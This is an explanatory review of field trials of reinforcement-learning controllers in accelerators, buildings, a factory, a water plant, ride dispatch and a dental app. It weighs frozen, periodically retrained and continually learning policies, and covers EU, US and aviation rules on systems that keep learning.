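*First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, with 12 days of tuning in April and May 2025. The trial used a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates protons along a spiral path. Cyclotrons drift as temperatures change and as their magnets respond to past settings, so they need continual retuning.

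The learner controlled the main magnet current, the voltage of one accelerating cavity and 12 smaller correction coils. The team pretrained it on a model built from more than 63 days of operating records. During the day it learned on the real machine, at a beam current of 20 microamperes, low enough to limit the damage from a mistake. Operators had scanned the main settings beforehand and set limits with some margin before the machine would shut down automatically. At night the learned policy ran for about 12 hours without further updates.

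The policy kept beam losses low enough to operate overnight and also worked at currents of up to 800 microamperes. But losses rose during the night and brief retraining restored performance, as one would expect if the machine had drifted while the policy stayed fixed. The evidence would be stronger if a second policy had kept learning through the same night.

Learning took a few hours for each machine configuration. Operators needed 9 or 10 minutes of fine-tuning for three of the four changes between configurations, and 47 minutes for the hardest. The times are not directly comparable, because the operators worked at a hundred times the current used to train the learner, but they show that the hours of learning are worthwhile only if they save work later.

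At CERN's Proton Synchrotron, a different team used policies that did not keep learning in service. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) describes how these policies were trained in simulation and then corrected phase and voltage errors in the working accelerator. The system is ready for production, but its training data are based on fixed machine conditions. The paper describes the need to retrain when conditions change as a general drawback compared with simpler controllers, and suggests that a conventional controller might be better if engineers can separate the settings well enough.

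Learning on real equipment can be faster than learning in simulation. In *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024), a trial interaction took 0.076 seconds on the real accelerator and 17.6 seconds in a simulator. The policy also needed no transfer from simulation to reality. On a plant this fast, a controller can gather more data in an hour than a heating controller could in years.

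### Two winters in an Indiana house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested a reinforcement learner and a model predictive controller in the same occupied house, for about a month each. Both chose hourly setpoints for a heat pump's thermostat. The model predictive controller ran in February and March 2023, alternating with periods in which the thermostat followed the occupants' schedule. The reinforcement learner ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025.

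The learner, Ibex-RL, also plans with a model, but it keeps adjusting six of the model's parameters and three weights that balance comfort against energy. It first learned from old records to imitate the existing controller. In service, it updated its parameters every two hours on the first day and every midnight after that.

| | Occupants' schedule | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
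|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The difference between the two controllers is not statistically significant, although the first row seems to favour the learner. The 95 per cent confidence interval in that row runs from 2.6 to 38.4 per cent. The second row suggests that much of the learner's saving came from keeping the house colder. The learner's predicted dissatisfaction exceeded the 10 per cent limit that practitioners usually accept.

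Occupants reported discomfort three times under the learner. The first report came on the second day, after the house had become cold, and the learner quickly gave more weight to comfort. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C. A fixed rule prohibited setpoints below 17 °C for both controllers, whatever their models predicted. It prevented extreme choices but not discomfort at 18 °C. Because the rule limited the setpoint rather than the room temperature, it would not have helped if the heat pump had failed.

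Learning moved some parameters to implausible values. The model describes the indoor temperature T by

C · dT/dt = (T_m − T)/R_m + (T_out − T)/R_out + Q + A·I,

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, T_m the temperature of the building's mass (such as its walls), Q the heat from the heating system and I the strength of the sunlight. C is the house's heat capacity, R_m and R_out are resistances to heat flow, and A is the effective area through which sunlight warms the house. During the month A became negative, so in the model sunshine cooled the house.

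Mulayim and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the learner did not explore, so its data made the parameters hard to tell apart, the same weakness that causes bursting in adaptive control. Its original training data also came from a house kept mostly at constant setpoints. From that data it had estimated T_m at 26.25 °C, although the occupants wanted 18 to 20 °C. The second is that the actual heating differed from the planned heating. The learner planned amounts of power but could only send a setpoint, and the thermostat acted on its own sensor in a different place.

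The controller still worked, partly because its model was an equation with a few physical parameters, and the form of that equation limited how wrong its predictions could be. A neural network has no comparable structure to limit its errors.

Failures of outside software and measurement systems interrupted the learner five times, for about seven days in total. Lost commands can also corrupt later learning. If a command to raise the setpoint never arrives, the house keeps cooling, but the log may record the command as carried out. Training on that record makes heating appear to have little effect. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the record for training.

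The trial cannot show whether continued learning helped overall, because no frozen copy of the learner ran for comparison. Continued learning corrected the cold start but also produced the negative solar area. The controllers ran in different winters, so the weather adjustment has to account for any other changes in the house or its use.

### Comparisons in other buildings

In *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers*, Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) controlled the valve that supplies water to heating pipes in an office ceiling in a Swiss research building. They pretrained a neural-network policy in simulation, let it continue learning in one office, then transferred it to a second. They report energy savings of 6 to 40 per cent over conventional controllers and a learning controller without pretraining. But they ran those alternatives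 in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the office, so any error in the twin also affects the reported savings.

BCOOLER, a learning controller that set targets for the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, was compared more carefully with the existing controller. The two alternated daily, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared periods with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. If BCOOLER found no safe action, it returned control to the existing system.

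The survey treats this as evidence from two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source establishing what kind of controller it was.

### A factory heating network

A frozen policy can fail in the field before the plant has changed. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The policy controlled a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. It had learned in a simulation that matched measured gas use to within 5 per cent and electricity use to within 6 per cent over two days. The existing controller followed fixed rules.

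| | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned policy | Factory: rules | Factory: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The simulation covered 90 days, but the real test covered only three for each controller, with different starting temperatures, so small differences in cost or emissions may mean little. The threefold rise in the temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because the system's main purpose is to maintain the heat supply.

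A fallback restored the rule-based controller whenever the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left a permitted range. During production, that range was 45 to 85 °C and the supply target was 70 °C. The fallback protected the plant, but the policy could still deliver heat well below the target without triggering it.

The policy constantly switched the heat store between charging and discharging and never used the second heat-and-power unit. It had no forecasts of demand or prices, and Lademann and colleagues suspect that it also gave too little weight to future rewards. It made a decision every three minutes, so a discount factor of 0.99, for example, would give a horizon of about 100 steps, or five hours, which is too short to plan for the next day's electricity prices.

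Other obstacles would also affect a controller that kept learning. The three temperature sensors in each store cannot show exactly how much heat it holds. Engineers have to weigh financial costs against wear and unreliable supply, which have no obvious price. Operators may distrust a policy that behaves very differently from the rules they know. If the plant ages or gains new equipment, a policy trained in simulation may need an updated simulation, retraining and a new search for good training settings. Lademann and colleagues consider online learning feasible there, but only with safe exploration and methods that need little data.

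### Water treatment in Alberta

Conditions at a drinking-water plant change in many of the ways that make online learning attractive. *GVFs in the real world* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studied a plant in Alberta, Canada, that records 480 sensor values every second. The plant takes in clean water from under the river ice in winter, but in spring melting snow carries soil and organic matter into the river. Sensors get dirty, and their readings jump when operators clean them. A new filter membrane changes the pressure. Several times a day the plant pumps water backwards through its filters, which changes the range of valid readings.

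The controller's own actions could also change the conditions it operates in. Adding chemicals affects the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, but adding too much can make the filter less efficient over months. Conditions also change within a single day, so daily updates might come too late, although they were sufficient for BCOOLER's buildings.

Janjua and colleagues trained neural networks to predict discounted sums of future sensor readings, but did not control the plant. Such a sum is like a value function with a sensor reading in place of the reward. Networks that kept learning predicted better than a version trained only on old records. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a learner and its frozen counterpart on data from real equipment. It was possible because predictions don't affect the plant, so both versions could receive the same data, whereas two controllers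 would each have produced different data.

Martha White and Adam White, two of the paper's co-authors, founded RL Core Technologies, which sells a learning controller for water plants. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* reports that the 2026 product learns from a year or two of records and then keeps adapting while in use. It can adjust chemical doses, pumps and aeration. Operators can take manual control at any time, both as a safeguard and to act on information the controller lacks, such as a football game that will raise demand.

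The company's chief executive told WaterWorld that a simulation predicted savings of 15 or 20 per cent for one customer, with plant data still to come. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where both founders are fellows, states in *From Research to Reality* that the technology raised efficiency by 10 to 20 per cent a year and runs in three plants in Alberta and British Columbia. Neither page includes details of what the controller replaced during the measurements or how the plants corrected for seasonal changes. The figures are therefore claims by the company and a closely connected institute, not results of a published trial.

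### Ride dispatch and a dental trial

Lyft's matching system is the largest well-documented case. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that continually updates its estimate of what a driver can expect to earn from each place and time. In 2021 Lyft ran a month-long switchback test in all its regions, alternating between the learner and the previous matching method. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after the learner took over, so each method had to run for more than four hours at a time.

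Requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent during the test. The company estimates the gain at more than $30 million a year, using its own models. An early version had recommended poor matches in a noticeable share of cases because it left out details of the market. Azagirre and colleagues chose a simple sum of learned factors over a deep network, which they considered too opaque for such a critical system. The success therefore provides little evidence about plasticity loss in neural networks. The ride-hailing company DiDi tested a similar online method and then fully deployed it in one large city, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022).

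Oralytics, a smartphone system that prompts people to brush their teeth, is smaller but has a better record of faults. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe a trial with 79 participants between September 2023 and July 2024. The learner decided twice a day whether to send each person a prompt and updated its model every Sunday. Because changes during a clinical trial make its results hard to reproduce, the team specified three fallbacks in advance:

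- If a phone did not receive a new schedule, it used the last one.
- If the system could not build a schedule, it chose each prompt with probability 0.5.
- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but left them out of the updates.

All three ran during the trial. The learning service went down for two days in November, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January, affecting 24. Their phones could follow old schedules during the outages because the system sent each phone a schedule for the next 70 days instead of a single decision. A separate fault made the data of seven participants unusable.

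These fallbacks dealt with broken software, not with a policy that had learned something harmful. Trella and colleagues checked the learning afterwards by simulating trials in which prompts had no benefit in a given situation. In some situations the real learner's preference was stronger than chance would explain, but in one its apparent progress seemed to be due to chance.

### What the record lacks

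The tests of learners that controlled real systems were mostly short, and none ran a frozen copy as a control.

| System | Updates during the test | Length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN ion ring | During operation | Hours per training run | Learner without pretraining |
| Swiss cyclotron | By day only | 12 days | Operators' reference settings |
| Indiana house | Nightly | One month | Two conventional controllers, in another winter |
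| Lyft | Continuous | One month | Previous matching method, in alternation |
| Oralytics | Weekly | Ten months | No other controller |

Lyft's system has been in service for longer, but a month-long test at launch cannot show how it performed later. Tests this short could easily miss slow damage to a network. The simulated ant began to collapse after 3 million steps. At one step every 3.6 seconds, the CERN ring would have to run for 125 days without interruption to reach that number. The house controller made at most a few dozen updates to nine parameters. These trials showed no gradual collapse, but that is weak evidence that it would not happen over several years.

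A learner's advantage over the old controller may come entirely from its initial training, in which case updates in service add only risk. Comparing the learner with a frozen copy of its first-day policy would test this. BCOOLER's daily alternation could include the frozen copy as a third controller. The copy would take up a third of the operating time and need the same safeguards as the learner.

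The published accounts describe failures only briefly. The collapse of TD3 at CERN gets one sentence, which omits how far efficiency fell and how long the collapse took. Lyft's poor early matches also get one sentence. The dated fault list from Oralytics is far more useful because it shows how many people each fault affected and which fallback ran. Engineers could reconstruct the behaviour of the X-15's adaptive controller from flight data decades later.

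The published cases also include no documented rollback. The cyclotron team repaired a decline by training further, and the factory's fallback switched to a different controller. Neither case tests whether restoring old parameters would work on a plant that has changed since engineers saved them. For data-centre cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. Companies may well have records of failed updates and rollbacks that they have little commercial reason to publish, so the published cases probably make online learning look more reliable than it is.

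## Should a deployed controller be frozen, retrained at intervals or left to learn?

Engineers have no field trials that compare controllers that keep learning with their frozen copies, so they have to choose between freezing, periodic retraining and continued learning based on arguments and simulations. For some equipment, the law also limits their options.

### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues argue for continued learning only in what they call measurable deployment, which has two conditions. A reward signal must still be available after the controller enters service, and the best possible policy must be unattainable, either because the controller can't represent it or because finding it would take more data, time or computing power than anyone has. A draughts program can fail the second condition, since researchers solved the game in 2007 and a program that plays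 the solution has nothing left to learn. A heating controller usually meets the second condition, because no finite training covers every combination of weather, wear and occupancy.

The argument for continued learning treats learning as a search through the policies a controller can represent, which ends when the controller is frozen. Freezing loses nothing if the controller has already found the best policy. If no reachable policy is best in every situation, the reward signal continues to provide information about where the current policy falls short, and a frozen controller can't use it to improve. Behdin and colleagues adopt a 2023 definition by Abel and colleagues, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning.

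They also cite a 2007 result in which a learner that kept adjusting beat one that converged, even though the environment never changed, because the learner couldn't observe the environment's full state. Similarly, in a building without an outdoor thermometer, a learner that follows the last few days' results partly makes up for the missing measurement.

The conclusion is about the best agent, however, and an engineer has to install a particular one. Some learner may beat every frozen policy even if the one being installed would ruin its own performance. The simulated ant whose performance collapsed on an unchanging floor would have done far better if it had been frozen after 3 million steps. Behdin and colleagues themselves point to evidence that Adam, the usual optimiser, adapts step sizes badly in a simple continual problem. The argument also doesn't specify how to measure performance.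 Average reward can favour a controller that earns slightly more reward on most days but burns out a motor once a year.

Their commercial evidence is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of continued learning. Cursor Tab, a code-completion program, handles over 400 million requests a day. Online reinforcement learning led it to show 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Training it once on users' responses and then freezing it might have produced much of that gain.

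### The Rusting Pendulum

For a direct comparison, Behdin and colleagues built a simulated pendulum that slowly rusts. A motor has to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there. At each step of length Δt, the rod's angular velocity ω changes to

ω + (3g/(2l) · y + 3/(ml²) · A − bω) Δt,

where g is gravity, l and m are the rod's length and mass, y is its sideways displacement and A is the motor's torque. The last term is friction. The coefficient b grows roughly with the square of time, plus some noise, so a torque that once raised the rod eventually fails to. The reward is −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001A²), with θ the angle from upright.

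The learner used Sarsa(λ), a method that updates its estimate of each action's value from the reward and the value of the next action. It chose among seven torques, kept a fixed step size of 0.1 and ran for 250,000 steps without a reset. For comparison, a second pendulum ran on a frozen copy of the learner's policy, replaced with a new copy every 30,000 steps.

On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies performed as well as the learner once it had converged. On the rusting pendulum, the frozen copies got worse as friction grew, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs, though individual runs failed in different ways.

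The second pendulum received a new frozen copy every 30,000 steps, so the experiment compared continued learning with periodic replacement, which is a fairly hard comparison for continued learning to win. In other respects the conditions favoured the learner. The change was gradual and went in one direction, the reward was exact, and letting the rod fall had no consequence except lost reward. The value function was a weighted sum of fixed features, so it had no hidden units that could become dormant. The frozen copies had also learned at one level of friction at a time. A policy trained in advance on the whole range of friction might have held up better, but the experiment did not include one.

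### What freezing buys

The case for freezing is that engineers can test a policy thoroughly, catalogue its failures and then rely on the results because the policy won't change. Most plants have too many combinations of sensor readings to test them all. Ten sensors with ten levels each give 10 billion combinations, which would take 116 days to check at a thousand a second. Engineers can test a sample instead. If a fixed policy completes 3,000 independent test episodes without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 episodes under those conditions. Each trouble-free episode in service adds to that evidence.

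If a controller updates its policy daily, yesterday's performance record is for a policy that has since been replaced. Successive policies are usually similar, so old tests still provide some evidence about the current one, but nobody knows how much.

How much evidence an update invalidates depends on how engineers divide up the system. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose writing down what each component assumes and what its outputs should satisfy. Engineers would keep these specifications as versioned documents and revise them along with the model, its training data and its conditions of use. A Simplex-style layer with a verified backup would run underneath. An update to the learner would then invalidate its performance tests but not the proof for the backup, which doesn't depend on the learner's parameters.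 Engineers would also need to recheck any monitoring thresholds they had set by testing the learner. The proposal is a research agenda, so nobody has yet measured how much retesting it would save.

Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is no safer in a changing world, since it either degrades or needs people to step in. That is true of the policy's results, but its behaviour doesn't change. A frozen heating policy still sets the valve as it did in tests, even when a worn boiler no longer warms the rooms. Engineers can therefore predict what the policy will do and use a new model of the boiler to work out the consequences. If the controller keeps learning, both its actions and their consequences are uncertain.

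### Retraining and the decline between versions

Periodic retraining keeps the policy fixed long enough to test it. Engineers collect records, train a new version, compare it with the old one and release it if it passes. Each version can start from a fresh network trained on all the records that are still valid, which avoids plasticity loss and much of the forgetting. The drawback is that performance declines between releases as conditions change.

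Suppose a fixed policy's monthly score falls by c points each month, and a new version costs K points in training, testing and disruption. With T months between versions, the average loss per month is

cT/2 + K/T,

which is smallest when T = √(2K/c). If c = 2 and K = 16, the best interval is four months, with 4 points lost to decline and 4 to retraining. If the plant ages four times as fast, the best interval halves to two months and the total loss doubles to 16.

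Lowering K shortens the interval too. With c = 2 and K = 1, engineers should retrain every month, at a total cost of 2. As K approaches zero, retraining becomes continuous learning. Cursor comes close to this because its makers can do much of their testing on live users, who lose only a keystroke to a poor suggestion. For a furnace, testing makes up most of K, so better training software hardly reduces it.

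Behdin and colleagues accept retraining as a form of learning, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, so the controller adapts only as fast as they notice a problem. Triggering retraining automatically would address this objection and still allow a test before release. The practical difference between retraining and continued learning is therefore whether each version passes a test before it controls the plant.

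### Where the disagreement lies

Most of the disagreement over whether to freeze a controller or let it keep learning disappears once people specify the plant. Supporters of continued learning tend to have in mind plants that change quickly, where the reward is dependable and mistakes do little harm, while supporters of freezing tend to imagine the opposite.

The choice depends partly on how the speed of change compares with the time needed to train and test a new version and the time an online learner needs to adapt. Suppose retraining and testing take a month and online adaptation takes three days. Retraining can then handle a change that unfolds over a year. A change that unfolds over two weeks is over before a tested version is ready, so online learning has an advantage. Both are too slow for a change that takes an hour, and the plant depends on its safety filter and backup.

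How often harmful updates can be tolerated depends on how much damage each one does and how well the backup limits it. Suppose continued learning gains 5 points a day more than periodic retraining, but a harmful update loses 1,000 points before operators stop it. Continued learning is then better only if harmful updates happen less than once in 200 days. A good backup that takes over early and cuts the loss to 100 points raises the tolerable rate to once in 20 days. If a harmful update destroys equipment worth a million points, it must happen less than once in 200,000 days, or about 550 years, a rate too low for any trial to verify.

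An untrustworthy reward rules out continued learning, whatever the other numbers are. Behdin and colleagues concede this and restrict their position to rewards that operators can trust. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which many instruments can score in the factory but which gets only sporadic feedback in a home. They also warn that a worn sensor can corrupt the learning signal. Their restriction excludes more cases than it seems to, because sensors wear out along with the rest of the plant. A learner may therefore lose its reliable reward just when the plant begins to need adaptation.

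### Ageing, faults and seasons

For a boiler that loses a few per cent of its strength each year, yearly retraining is probably the best choice, because the decline between versions is small and there is time to test each one. Continued learning would follow the change just as well, but it would gain little over the retrained policy and would mean a year of untested updates. The case for continued learning is stronger when equipment ages faster. CERN's stripping foil lasts about two weeks, which is too short to retrain and test a policy. Even there, a frozen policy might follow much of the drift if it received the learner's measurement of the foil's age.

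After a sudden fault, such as a valve that sticks half open, the backup controller should take over first. The learner has no data from the damaged plant, and it would be exploring just after the safe limits had changed. Once the plant is stable, engineers can collect data and retrain. This approach fails if the backup can't run the damaged plant, or if the plant can't stop, like an aircraft in flight. The controller may then have to adapt during the emergency. It has to do so within seconds, which favours a policy trained beforehand on many kinds of fault over one that starts learning when the fault occurs.

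A frozen policy suits seasonal changes, provided that its training covered a full year and it can observe the weather. A controller that keeps learning could forget over the summer how to handle winter, and there is little reason to take that risk when the seasonal pattern is known from the start. If one policy can't cover the year, engineers can save one for each season and retest it before that season returns.

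Most plants age, develop faults and go through seasonal changes at the same time, which is a good reason to split the controller and let only part of it learn.

### Letting only part of the controller learn

Electronic Design's *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a PID controller stays in the main loop and a learner gradually adjusts its gains. A real-time processor runs the loop, and a second processor runs the learner at a slower rate, so the learner's calculations can't delay commands to the plant. The typical workflow in the article is training in a digital twin, extensive validation, limited online learning and then continuous monitoring.

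With so few learned numbers, the projection method from adaptive control becomes useful again. Rohrs's simulated plant is stable for gains between 0 and about 17. If the learner may only choose gains from 2 to 8, every fixed gain is stable, even if the actuator becomes twice as strong. The learner also has to hold each gain long enough for the plant to settle, because rapid switching between stable gains can make a loop unstable.

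According to Electronic Design, this arrangement preserves existing safety certifications, but that depends on what the certificate covers. If an inspector approved the loop at only one setting, a learner that changes the setting takes the loop outside the approved design. Approving the whole range from 2 to 8 would avoid the problem.

Alternatively, the learner can choose the setpoint and leave a conventional controller to hold it, as in the Indiana house and BCOOLER's buildings. Limits on the setpoint are easy to state and check, though they didn't keep the Indiana occupants comfortable. A better setpoint also can't fix a poorly tuned conventional controller.

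Having few parameters doesn't prevent drift either, as the Indiana learner's negative solar area showed. But an engineer can see at once that a negative area is wrong, whereas a single neural network weight can't be interpreted by itself.

Another compromise is a policy with fixed weights and a memory of recent events, which adapts without weight updates that would need testing. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a limited memory is enough for such a policy to explore and to connect results with the actions that caused them.

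### Learning after deployment under European law

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but only if they count as high-risk. For controllers, this often depends on whether they are safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The exclusion would probably cover a learner that trims heating setpoints below an independent safety cut-out, but not one that regulates the boiler's pressure.

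*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and its provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Backup or fail-safe plans are one accepted way to make the system robust. If the system keeps learning, the provider must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A robot that learns to fall by training on its own records of falling is an extreme example of this feedback.

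*Article 43* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes made by continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered them.

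The Act thus permits online learning within a plan, but the plan is difficult to write. A provider could state that nine parameters will change at most once a week, within given ranges, and that the system will restore the last approved values if performance falls below a given level. It is much harder to say in advance how a system will change if it uses a neural network whose weights can all change freely. The rule therefore probably favours designs in which only a few parameters can change. Its application is still uncertain, and the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, finds it unclear how the rule fits with European medical device law.

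The 2026 regulation postponed the main requirements, including Article 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by other European safety laws. The regulation did not postpone Article 43, but it did postpone the requirements that Article 43 assessments check. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, which raises the question of whether learning in the field counts as such a change.

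Industrial machinery now follows a separate route. By August 2028, the European Union will add requirements to its machinery law that reflect Article 15 and several other parts of the Act. These requirements need not reflect Article 43, so makers of learning machines can't yet assume that its exemption for planned changes will carry over.

### Medical devices in the United States and European aviation

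US law has a similar arrangement for medical equipment, such as an insulin pump that adapts to its user. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the product. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Modifications that follow the authorised plan need no new application. The plan can include automatic updates, but the manufacturer must be able to verify each kind of change, so a pump that learned every minute would have to test itself every minute.

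European aviation is stricter so far. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to a summary on the blog 120magl, the specifications exclude online learning systems and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, including those built by supervised and unsupervised learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to adapt the framework to each branch of aviation.

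The evidence that EASA (2026) described to Asian and Pacific regulators in September fits a frozen policy much better than a learning one. It includes tests of the system within a declared range of operation, monitoring for degradation and drift in service, and configuration control, which means knowing which version is installed where. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, every aircraft in a fleet would soon have a different version. EASA also lists reinforcement learning among the emerging technologies still up for discussion, so even a policy frozen before its first flight may have to wait for later rules.
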